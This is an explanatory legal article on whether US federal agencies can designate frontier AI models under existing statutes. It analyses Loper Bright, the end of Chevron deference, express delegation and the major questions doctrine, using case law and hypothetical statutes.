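# Loper Bright, the major questions doctrine and the power of US agencies to designate AI models

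## What it means for an agency to designate an AI model

In United States law, a designation is an official decision that a named thing or person, or any that meets set criteria, falls into a category with legal consequences. Federal agencies often make such decisions. The Secretary of State designates foreign terrorist organizations, and a bank that finds it holds money belonging to one must freeze and report it. The Environmental Protection Agency designates hazardous substances, and a company that spills enough of one must report the spill. To designate an AI model, an agency would similarly single out a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given time, though legal definitions differ) or its developer, and the decision would impose duties or limits that don't apply to ordinary software.

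Whether an agency can designate an AI model depends on what Congress has enacted and how courts interpret it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly authorized it. Both doctrines matter a good deal for AI because most of the statutes an agency might use predate frontier models.

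### The parts of a designation

A designation has four parts: a category, its criteria, a finding that a particular model meets them, and the consequences. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2, contains all four. The category is the "covered frontier model", and the criterion is a threshold of cyber capability that officials set through classified benchmarks. The Director of the National Security Agency makes the finding. The consequence is a voluntary arrangement under which a developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

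A category of AI models needs a definition, and the legal force of that definition depends on who writes it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, separates statutory definitions, which a legislature enacts, from regulatory definitions, which an agency issues. A statutory definition binds both the agency and the courts. An agency's definition stands only if Congress gave the agency power to write it or a court reads the statute the same way.

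Criteria may be fixed or may change with the field. The usual fixed criterion is a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements based on the number of operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Anyone with the training records can check this number, but the threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same computing power. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants definitions to keep up with those gains. It points to the European Union's AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and allows the European Commission to amend the thresholds, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. American regulation already uses comparative tests elsewhere. A LawAI post draws a parallel with generic drugs, which get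 a lighter review from the Food and Drug Administration if the manufacturer shows that they are similar enough to an approved drug.

The criteria can also describe a company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to aim frontier regulation at large AI developers rather than at models or uses, on the ground that American law has long regulated entities in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. An agency can designate a company for reasons that have little to do with any one model. In February 2026, the Defense Department labeled the AI developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting military and surveillance uses of its models (Brennan Center, *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026). A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

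The finding applies the criteria to a particular case. If the criterion is a compute threshold, the finding takes little more than comparing two numbers. A legislature may even do without an official finding, so that any model over the threshold is automatically in the category and the developer has to recognize that its model qualifies. A capability test requires expert judgment, and experts disagree. Agencies made findings of this sort long before AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes *Gray v. Powell* (1941), in which an agency had to decide whether a railroad that burned coal, and had contracts with several mines, was a coal "producer". The Supreme Court let the agency's answer stand because Congress had given it that decision to make.

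### From a public list to a ban

The consequences of a designation vary more than any other part of it. In the lightest case, an agency publishes a list and requires nothing of the companies on it, although customers and insurers may draw their own conclusions. A heavier designation requires the developer to tell the government about a training run, a test result or an accident. Testing duties are heavier still. They may apply before or after release, and either the government or an outside auditor runs the tests.

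Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until an agency approves it, so agency delay or silence is enough to keep the model off the market. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study that favors such "approval regulation" for dangerous AI, identifies the administrative constraints on agency rulemaking as the largest obstacle to it. The study also favors classifying dangerous research as secret, and expects the main obstacle there to be the constitutional rules against prior restraints on speech.

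A ban is the heaviest consequence, and it can apply to only some users. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. An agency needs more legal support as the consequence gets heavier. Publishing a list of impressive models takes little from anyone, but an agency that uses that list to stop sales must be able to point to a law that authorizes it to do so.

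### Where an agency's power comes from

A private company may do whatever the law does not forbid, but a federal agency, which Congress creates by statute, may do to private parties only what a statute authorizes. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. An agency's expertise or the urgency of a problem does not give it that power.

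An executive order does not give agencies new powers either. It is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use it to set priorities, to tell agencies how to exercise powers they already hold, or to exercise the president's own powers under the Constitution or a statute. When President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power, and the mills went back to their owners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) applies the same reasoning to frontier models. It argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system in June 2026 without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The June order invokes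 no particular statute and disclaims any mandatory license.

The administration has since used firmer language. In October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage, and called the process "not optional". The full statement, printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cites no statute, and the reporters noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. It does mention a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump has called his September accord with them "morally binding", and that the task force's first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. In early December the task force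 and the companies agreed on deadlines under the accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors. A report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) described the accord as nonbinding.

Companies may well comply anyway. As the Brennan Center observed of the June order, developers know that going ahead without the government's approval could bring legal and financial backlash. That risk gives the government leverage, which may be very effective. But to have a court compel a company that refused, the government's lawyers would have to cite a statute or a binding contract rather than a moral obligation.

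### The position in December 2026

No federal statute in force in early December 2026 names frontier models as a regulated category. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a federal approach based largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships and agencies' existing powers, and listed required testing before release among the matters Congress might consider. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI proposals as of December 4, none of which was law. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that the administration had not released its voluntary framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

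An agency that wants to impose a binding designation today must therefore rely on a general statute, one written without AI models in mind but in words broad enough that they might cover them. The agency has to persuade a court that words about exports or industrial products, for example, apply to a set of numerical weights on a server. Much of the difficulty would disappear if Congress had written "frontier model" into a statute and specified what an agency may do about one.

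Neither *Loper Bright* nor the major questions doctrine applies to state AI laws. *Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which does not govern state agencies, and the major questions doctrine concerns what Congress has delegated to federal agencies. A state legislature has general power to make law and needs no grant from Congress. California enacted the category, the threshold and the duties in SB 53 itself, and California officials enforce them under California law. Developers can challenge a state AI law on other grounds, for instance that it conflicts with a federal statute or restricts speech. State reporting duties already exist, though LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticizes them for requiring developers to report safety incidents without settling what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. In November,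 Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, still discussed federal incident reporting as something Congress could set up.

Commentators disagree about whether states should be doing this work. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress must control AI because it is so central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, sees an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, for states to act unless Congress does.

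### Rules and orders

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how federal agencies act and how courts review them. It divides most agency action into rules and orders. A rule usually governs future conduct and applies to everyone who fits its terms. To make one, the agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final text with its reasons. This process can take a year or more. An order settles a particular matter, such as whether an applicant gets a license or a company must stop a practice. It is different from an executive order. But the APA's definition of a rule also includes statements of "particular applicability", so an agency can make a rule about a single company.

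An agency could define "frontier model" and set the criteria by rule, then issue an order finding that a named model meets them. Or it could issue an order to one developer without first making a rule, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court left the choice between rule and order largely to agencies, though a statute can take it away.

A rule gives all developers warning and a chance to object before it binds them. An agency can issue an order overnight, and the recipient's competitors may not learn what standard it applied. However, a company that the government singles out on its own particular facts generally has a constitutional claim to notice and a chance to respond, which nobody has against a rule of general application. National security complicates both routes, since the APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions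 from notice and comment. An agency cannot enlarge its powers by choosing one form over the other, so if no statute allows it to restrict AI models, it cannot do so by either rule or order.

### What a court may ask

Suppose that decades ago Congress told a department to list "hazardous industrial equipment" and to forbid the sale of listed items until they pass inspection. The department now lists a frontier model, and the developer sues.

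The court may first ask whether the statute grants this power at all, including whether a model is "equipment" and whether it is "industrial." Under the APA the court decides questions of law, and since *Loper Bright* it uses its own judgment and owes no deference to the department's answer.

The developer may then argue that a power this large requires a clear grant. The word "equipment" may cover software, but that reading would give the department a veto over the products of a huge industry, based on a word chosen with presses and boilers in mind. If the major questions doctrine applies, a plausible reading of the word is not enough.

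The remaining question is whether the department used its power reasonably. Lawyers call this arbitrary-and-capricious review, a term from the APA. The court assumes that the agency has authority and looks at how it reached its decision: whether it considered the important aspects of the problem, whether the evidence supports the finding, and whether the explanation makes sense. The standard example is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, decided that drivers would detach the belts, and scrapped the entire requirement without considering whether to require airbags alone. Their power over car safety was not in doubt, but they lost because they had not thought the decision through. In the AI case, the developer might show that the department never tested the model, tested an older version,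 or ignored evidence that a weaker model on open sale could do the same things.

*Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine concern whether an agency has the power to act, and they leave arbitrary-and-capricious review largely unchanged. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts still review an agency's use of policy discretion deferentially where Congress has granted that discretion. Disputes over the finding will therefore usually be about whether it was reasonable, while disputes over the category or the consequences will usually be about the agency's power. Disputes over the criteria can be about either, depending on whether Congress gave the agency the job of writing them.

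If a court rejects a designation as unreasonable, the agency can often run better tests, write a better explanation and issue the same designation again. Better evidence about the model won't help if the court rules that the agency lacked the power to make the designation. The agency then has to find another statute or wait for Congress.

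## Loper Bright: courts decide what the statute means

For forty years, judges had to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable, even when they thought another was better. This rule was known as Chevron deference, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Under it, an agency that wanted to designate a frontier model would often have needed only a reasonable argument that an older statute's words covered the model. The Court abolished the rule in *Loper Bright* in June 2024, so the agency would now have to persuade judges that its interpretation is the best one.

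### Chevron's two steps

Chevron concerned the Clean Air Act, which required a permit for a new or modified "stationary source" of air pollution but did not specify whether a source was one piece of equipment or a whole plant. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan chose the whole plant. A company could then replace a single device without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Supreme Court upheld that choice using a two-step test, which lower courts soon applied to agencies across the government.

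At step one of the Chevron test, a court used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly answered the question in dispute. If it had, that answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court asked at step two only whether the agency's interpretation was permissible. If the agency later changed its interpretation, courts gave the new one the same deference as the old.

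*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock 2024) illustrates Chevron deference with a Department of Energy regulation that set efficiency standards for motors of up to three horsepower. The department's statute covered "small electric motors", and manufacturers objected that a motor of more than one horsepower isn't small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and upheld the regulation because the department's interpretation was reasonable, without having to decide for itself whether a three-horsepower motor is small.

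According to the Congressional Research Service, courts deferred to agencies under Chevron because they presumed that Congress, by leaving a statute ambiguous, had handed the question to the agency. They also thought that agencies knew their subjects better than judges did, and that officials who answer to an elected president had a stronger claim to make policy.

By 2024 the Chevron test had acquired many exceptions. It applied mainly to rules that had gone through notice and comment and to formal adjudications, and never to an agency's reading of a statute that another agency administered. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, but lower courts still did so regularly.

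### The herring case

The case that ended Chevron came from the Atlantic herring fishery. Federal law allows the National Marine Fisheries Service to require observers on fishing boats. The law requires three groups of vessels to pay for their observers, and Atlantic herring boats are not among them. In 2020 the agency told herring boats to pay anyway, at up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut a vessel's annual returns by up to 20%. Family fishing businesses sued. A federal appeals court saw "some question" about what Congress had intended, so it deferred to the agency.

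In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six justices that the lower courts had used the wrong test. The opinion rests on section 706 of the APA, under which a reviewing court must "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section requires courts to defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices, but it sets no deferential standard for questions of law. Roberts inferred that Congress meant courts to use their own judgment on legal questions, as they traditionally had.

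Roberts also rejected Chevron's central presumption, that Congress gives an agency the power to interpret a statute by leaving it ambiguous. The ambiguity may exist only because Congress never thought of the problem or drafted badly. In cases with no agency involved, judges routinely resolve ambiguous statutes by deciding which meaning is best, not just which are permissible. They must now do the same in agency cases: "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."

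The justices had agreed to decide only whether to keep Chevron, so they sent the question of who should pay for the observers back to the lower courts. An agency that once won under Chevron may still win if a court finds that its interpretation is also the best one.

Justice Kagan argued in dissent that section 706 does not settle whether courts may defer to agencies. In her view, a court still decides a question of law when it asks whether an agency's interpretation is reasonable. She noted that Congress explicitly called for "de novo" review, in which a court starts afresh, elsewhere in the section but not for statutory interpretation. She also pointed to Supreme Court decisions of the 1940s that had deferred to agencies, including *Gray v. Powell*, the coal "producer" case. If the APA restated the law of its day, as the majority agreed, she reasoned that it could hardly have banned a practice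 courts were then using. The majority answered that those decisions concerned applying a term to particular facts, and that the Court had not followed them consistently.

Kagan has a point about the text of section 706. The majority conceded in a footnote that the section does not expressly tell courts to decide legal questions de novo, and replied that some things go without saying. But the dispute is now mostly of historical interest. Mulvey and Pepson note that the Court stated in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that courts generally review an agency's interpretation of a statute de novo.

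Because the Court based its decision on the APA, which is a statute, Congress could probably pass another statute telling courts to defer to a particular agency on a particular term. Justice Thomas, who joined the majority, wrote separately that Chevron also violated the Constitution's separation of powers. If a majority ever adopted that view, Congress would lose that option.

### Artificial intelligence as the test case

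At the oral argument in January 2024, Kagan used a hypothetical AI law to show why Congress might want agencies to fill gaps. Roll Call reported her saying that Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on such a subject. Fortune (2024) summarized her point as being that it is unreasonable to expect legislators to write detailed laws for a technology that changes so fast. In her dissent, she included AI in a list of matters that judges would now control, asking "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

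The majority addressed the general argument that agencies should resolve ambiguities in technical statutes, though it did not discuss AI. Roberts wrote that courts interpreted such statutes before 1984, and that they have the help of briefs from the parties and outside experts as well as the agency's own experience. An agency's view may be especially informative when it rests on facts within its expertise. If Congress dislikes a court's interpretation, it can amend the statute.

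The strength of this answer depends on the question. Suppose the dispute is over whether the word "equipment" covers a file of numerical weights. An engineer can explain what weights are and how they run on a chip, but the remaining question is about English and about Congress, and judges are reasonably well placed to answer it. One of Kagan's better examples, by contrast, was a statute that protects any "distinct" population of an animal species. She doubted that a judge could use a dictionary to decide whether Washington State's gray squirrels qualify. A law about "dangerous" or "highly capable" models would raise similar problems, since those terms would mean little without a view about tests, margins and acceptable risk.

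Amending the statute also helps least in fields where technology changes quickly. Bullock, writing before the decision, observed that courts had been especially deferential to agencies on technical questions in these fields. The agencies that regulate them therefore had the most deference to lose. They also tend to rely on old statutes, which have many gaps when applied to products that nobody had imagined when the statutes were written.

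### What an agency can still rely on

Courts still give some weight to an agency's view of its statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), that weight depends on the view's thoroughness, reasoning and consistency over time, and the court may still reject it. Bullock doubts that this is deference at all, since courts give weight to any argument to the extent that it is persuasive.

In *Loper Bright*, the Court particularly valued interpretations that an agency adopted around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept ever since. Mulvey and Pepson think the Court now treats early adoption and consistent use as the main reasons to respect an agency's interpretation. An agency that first claimed in 2026 that a statute from the 1970s covers AI models would have neither, so it would have to rely on its expertise and the quality of its reasoning.

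Courts defer more to agencies on facts than on the meaning of statutes. When an agency finds that a model completed a simulated cyberattack in a given number of hours, the court asks whether the evidence supports the finding. Courts review policy choices within the agency's powers under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, which is also deferential. In *Seven County*, for example, the Supreme Court insisted on de novo review of statutory interpretation but told judges to give substantial deference to an agency's decisions about how much detail an environmental study needs.

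Mixed questions of law and fact require an agency to apply a statutory word to particular circumstances. In 1944 the Supreme Court deferred to an agency's answer to one such question, whether newspaper sellers were "employees" under labor law. The *Loper Bright* majority described that decision as limited to its kind of case and did not say clearly whether such deference continues. Kagan said she would be glad if it did, because it would preserve much of *Chevron*, but she suspected that the majority had no such intention. The uncertainty matters for AI because an agency deciding whether a named model, with its particular test results, is a "hazardous system" is answering a mixed question.

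The Supreme Court also said that earlier rulings upholding specific agency actions under Chevron remain good law, including the ruling on stationary sources. A challenger needs a special reason to overturn one, beyond the fact that the judges deferred to the agency. Sohoni, in *Lessons from the End of Chevron*, counts these thousands of protected decisions as one sign of how much the Court preserved. They do little to protect a new designation of an AI model, because no court upheld one while Chevron was in force. They also don't protect interpretations that nobody had challenged before 2024.

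### Express delegation and its limits

After *Loper Bright*, nothing helps an agency more than a clause in which Congress gave it discretion. When the best reading of a statute is that the agency gets to choose, a court follows the statute by upholding the agency's choice. The opinion describes three forms of express delegation.

Congress may authorize an agency to define a term. Federal wage law, for example, exempts certain companions for elderly and infirm people "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary" of Labor. Nuclear safety law requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation.

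Congress may also set up a scheme and leave the agency to "fill up the details", a phrase from an 1825 case about court procedure. Or it may use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", which leaves the agency room for judgment. The Court's example is a provision that requires the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary".

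A court reviewing a delegation of any of these kinds checks that the Constitution allows Congress to delegate the power, then decides for itself how far the delegation extends. Within those limits, it asks only whether the agency's choice was reasonable and reached in a reasoned way.

In *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, Hickman and Wildermuth distinguish clauses that give an agency specific authority over a subject from general clauses that let it make rules to carry out a statute. They argue that courts should apply the more restrained review to specific authority, including hybrids of the two kinds, and interpret the statute independently when the agency has only the general clause. This is a proposal by two law professors, and courts may draw the line elsewhere. The distinction does guard against bringing Chevron back in practice. Many agencies have some general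 power to make rules, and Chevron would in effect return if that power were enough to earn deference on the meaning of every word in a statute.

The Fifth Circuit's September 2024 decision in *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* shows how the limits work. Federal law exempts executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime pay, and lets the Secretary of Labor "define and delimit" those categories. In 2019 the department raised the minimum salary for the exemption from $455 to $684 a week. A Texas fast-food operator objected that the statute concerns employees' work and doesn't mention their pay.

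The Fifth Circuit upheld the increase. Congress had explicitly authorized the department to define the terms, and salary is a plausible sign of whether someone really is an executive. The department had also used salary tests for more than eighty years, which gave its position added weight under *Skidmore*. But the court warned that the power had limits, and that a salary test that effectively replaced the statutory categories would raise serious problems, since Congress had exempted people by their role.

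Two months later a federal district court in Texas struck down a 2024 rule that raised the minimum salary in stages to $1,128 a week. The rule would have removed the exemption from about four million workers whose duties had not changed. The judge found that the department had exceeded its authority because salary had come to outweigh duties. Both cases involved the same statute and the same power to define, and differed only in the size of the minimum.

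A compute threshold, like a salary threshold, is easy to measure and stands in for something harder to measure. An agency with the power to define "dangerous model" could probably use 10^26 operations as one sign of danger. The number would be harder to defend once developers could build equally capable models with far less computing power, because the threshold would then separate models by how efficiently companies had trained them.

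### Older words and new products

Most statutes that an agency might apply to AI lack such a clause, so the court must find the best reading on its own. Two decisions from 2025 reached opposite results.

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court considered kits of parts for making guns at home. The kits became popular long after the Gun Control Act of 1968, and their makers sold them without serial numbers or background checks. The Act covers any weapon that will fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule that treated some of the kits as firearms.

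The Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Gorsuch, perhaps the Court's strongest critic of Chevron, wrote the opinion without deferring to the bureau. He reasoned that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one, as when a novelist asks a friend to read a "novel" that still lacks an ending. One kit before the Court contained everything needed to build a pistol, and a person with common tools could build it in about twenty minutes. Gorsuch also cited the bureau's long practice of treating some unfinished gun frames as covered, which he took as evidence of what the statute meant.

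The victory was limited. The challengers had attacked the entire rule before the bureau applied it to anyone, so the government only had to show that the statute covers some kits. The Court accepted that others might be too incomplete to count. Still, the decision is the best evidence that *Loper Bright* does not confine old statutes to old products. The Court had already said in *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018) that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, but that new applications can arise as the world changes.

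The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did worse with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It may impose the necessary rules only on providers of a "telecommunications service". Congress excluded providers of an "information service", which it defined in 1996 as offering a "capability" to acquire, store, retrieve or otherwise handle information via telecommunications. In 2024 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, arguing that a broadband provider mostly carries data between customers and other companies' websites.

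In January 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit set the order aside. The court held that broadband providers offer an information service, as the statute defines it, because they give their customers the capability to retrieve information. The FCC had changed its position repeatedly since 2002, and under *Chevron* the courts had upheld it each time. The Sixth Circuit said that *Loper Bright* allowed it to end the FCC's vacillations.

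The two agencies had similar tasks but worked from different statutory texts. The firearms bureau could point to language about conversion that fit an unfinished product, and to a fairly steady practice. The FCC faced a detailed definition that weighed against it, and it had argued both sides of the question in the past. Under Chevron, both agencies might well have won.

### A worked example: is a model a "control system"?

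A hypothetical 1976 statute forbids anyone to sell a "control system for use in a power plant or waterworks" until a federal department has tested it. The statute does not define "control system", but other sections refer to the system's manufacturer, serial number and installation. The department has general power to make rules to carry out the statute. In 2027, after notice and comment, it issues a rule that "control system" includes every frontier model capable of operating plant machinery. It also designates one model by name, and that model's developer sues.

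Under Chevron, the court would first ask whether Congress had settled the matter. A dictionary from 1976 defines a system as a set of connected parts that form a whole, and engineers of the time used the word for software as well as machines. The references to serial numbers and installation suggest hardware but don't exclude anything else. The court would call the term ambiguous and go to step two, where the department would explain that models can now do the work that banks of relays and switches did in 1976, and that a testing law that left them out would miss the main risk. That interpretation is reasonable, so the court would uphold the designation.

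After *Loper Bright*, the court has to decide what the phrase best means, and it would probably divide the department's rule in two. If a company connects a model to a waterworks' pumps and valves and sells the whole arrangement to a city, that product is a control system for use in a waterworks, even though nobody could have built it in 1976. *VanDerStok* and *Wisconsin Central* both support covering it.

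The general-purpose model on the developer's own servers is harder to fit within the statute. It controls no machinery until someone connects it, and the developer sells it for writing, coding and many other purposes. The words "for use in a power plant or waterworks" describe what a product is sold to do, whereas the department's rule depends on what a model is able to do. The department could not easily rely on a comparison with an unfinished gun, because the gun statute expressly covered things that may readily be converted and this statute has no such words. Evidence from the department's engineers about the model's abilities, however persuasive, would not show that Congress had regulated ability. The department would therefore lose the designation but keep its power over companies that sell AI controls to utilities.

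If Congress added words to the statute so that it covered any "control system, as the Secretary defines that term by regulation", the court would ask whether the department's definition stays within the outer limits of the phrase, instead of looking for the single best definition. The department could probably include a model that its developer markets to utilities, even before anybody has connected it to a pump, because Congress left the department to settle details such as when a product becomes a "system". It still could not include every capable model, because the words "for use in a power plant or waterworks" would then have no effect, and the department would have repeated the mistake of the 2024 salary rule.

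In either version, the developer would also argue under the major questions doctrine that a power over all frontier models is too important to rest on such words.

### How much has changed

The best-known figures on how much deference helped agencies predate *Loper Bright*. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts had reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when the court applied *Chevron*, 56% under *Skidmore* and about 39% when the court reviewed the question de novo.

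The difference between these figures is not enough to predict that agencies will now lose twice as often or more, because judges may have been readier to apply *Chevron* when they already favored the agency. They also had less reason to mention it when they thought the agency was plainly wrong. The mix of cases changes too, since agencies that expect stricter review may issue more cautious rules, and a new administration may stop defending its predecessor's. The Congressional Research Service thought that the end of *Chevron* might reduce agencies' success in the lower courts, but that judges might offset the loss by relying more on *Skidmore* or by finding more delegations of authority to agencies.

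Commentators disagree sharply about how much the decision changed. Many saw it as a judicial power grab, and Kagan wrote that the majority had made itself "the country's administrative czar". Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, considers this greatly exaggerated. He reads the opinion mainly as a statement of principle, that judges have the last word on law, and thinks courts can still weigh the considerations that mattered under Chevron, though under different headings. The opinion criticized no agency interpretation that courts had upheld. Judges also still have limited time and technical knowledge, so they will often have good reason to listen to the agency.

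Sohoni similarly predicts that agencies may now get from delegation the authority they used to get from ambiguity. A court can find that Congress gave an agency broad power to choose, and so reach the same result as under Chevron. Hickman and Wildermuth take a middle position. They think that agencies can still regulate, but that the move from ambiguity to delegation is a real change, and that its size depends on where courts draw the line between the two.

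The argument that Loper Bright changed little is weaker for AI than for government as a whole. It is strongest for agencies whose modern statutes delegate many decisions to them, or whose old interpretations courts have already approved. An agency applying a general statute to frontier models for the first time may have neither advantage. Bullock expected the loss of Chevron to discourage agencies from adopting controversial interpretations, an effect that would not appear in counts of court decisions. Agency lawyers who would once have approved a designation as defensible must now ask whether a judge who need not defer would read the statute the same way.

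## The major questions doctrine: when a plausible reading is not enough

An agency can have a good textual argument and still lose, because the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization for a power of vast significance. Judges reasoned this way long before the doctrine had a name. *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine*, an analysis by the law firm Hunton, traces the name's first use in a Supreme Court opinion to a 2019 dissent by Justice Gorsuch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine*, no majority opinion used the name before 2022. That year, the Supreme Court adopted it and explained how the doctrine works in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

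### The Clean Power Plan

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which dates from 1970, directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit pollution from stationary sources such as power plants. The agency must first identify the "best system of emission reduction" that has a proven record, taking account of cost, energy needs and side effects. It then sets the limit at the emission level plants would achieve by applying that system. For existing plants, Section 111(d) covers pollutants that the Act's other main programs leave out.

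For decades the "system" was something a plant could install or do, such as a filter for acid mist or a flare to burn off landfill gas. In 2015 the EPA under President Obama issued the Clean Power Plan, which used section 111(d) to limit carbon dioxide from coal and gas plants. Coal plants already ran at close to their best efficiency, so improving them would cut emissions only slightly. The agency therefore added two measures it called "generation shifting" to its "best system", moving electricity production from coal to gas and from both to wind and solar. An operator could run its plant less, invest in cleaner plants, or buy credits from producers that had cut their emissions (cap-and-trade).

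The EPA used models to project that coal could fall from 38% of the country's electricity in 2014 to 27% by 2030. It converted that shift into limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without some generation shifting. The limits were even stricter than those for new plants. The agency expected compliance to cost billions of dollars, dozens of coal plants to close and tens of thousands of jobs to be lost.

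The rule never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, and the EPA under President Trump repealed it in 2019, arguing that section 111 allows only measures at an individual plant. An appeals court rejected that interpretation in 2021. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Biden administration had decided to write a new rule, but six justices still ruled on the old one, holding that Congress had not given the EPA the power to base limits on generation shifting.

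### Why the Court called the power major

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, considered a threshold question before turning to the meaning of "system". He asked whether this was one of the "extraordinary cases" in which the history, breadth and significance of a claimed power give judges a reason to hesitate. If it was, the EPA would need more than a plausible reading of the statute.

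The EPA had used section 111(d) only a handful of times in 45 years. It had based all its earlier limits on making the regulated plant run more cleanly, and once a plant did that, the agency could require nothing more. In the Clean Power Plan, the EPA was deciding how much of the country's electricity should come from coal. Roberts thought this theory would also let the agency force coal plants to stop generating power altogether.

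The government pointed to a 2005 rule on mercury that had relied on trading. Roberts answered that the EPA had calculated the mercury limit from equipment that plants could install, and had offered trading only as a way to comply. The government also argued that the statute ruled out any shift that was exorbitantly costly or threatened the electricity grid. Roberts thought this made matters worse, because it left it to the EPA alone to judge how high energy prices could go and how fast the country could give up coal. The agency had told Congress in a budget request that understanding the electricity system required expertise it had not traditionally needed. Congress had also repeatedly rejected bills to create a cap-and-trade program for carbon, which is roughly what the rule at issue would have done.

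### Why the word "system" did not suffice

The EPA therefore had to show clear authorization, and its only support was the phrase "best system of emission reduction". Roberts accepted that generation shifting is a system in the dictionary sense, but wrote that almost anything is and that the word without context is "an empty vessel".

The government's best textual argument drew on the Clean Air Act's acid rain program. The Act calls this cap-and-trade scheme an "emission allocation and transfer system", so the government argued that trading could be a "system" under section 111 too. Roberts replied that Congress had set the acid rain cap itself and allowed trading as a means of meeting it, whereas the EPA was using trading to decide how low the cap should be. He added that when Congress amended the Act in 1990, it expressly provided for trading in other programs but not in section 111.

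The Supreme Court held that the word "system" does not authorize a nationwide move away from coal, but it did not say how much smaller a shift would be acceptable. It also expressly declined to decide whether "system" covers only measures at individual plants. This left agencies without a definition of the term they had to apply.

### The signs of a major question

The Supreme Court has never given a formula for the doctrine, so lawyers predict when it will apply from signs that recur in the decisions, usually several at once. Cost is the easiest to measure. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Secretary of Education relied on the HEROES Act of 2003, which lets him "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency. His plan would have cancelled up to $20,000 for some borrowers (Congressional Research Service, 2023) and about $430 billion of loan principal in all (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme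 Court Decides Biden v. Nebraska*, 2023). The Court ruled against him six to three, but the doctrine was only part of the basis for its decision. Baumann's *Let's talk about that Barrett concurrence* describes Roberts as using it in a separate part of the opinion to reject the government's arguments that the Act was broad and meant for emergencies.

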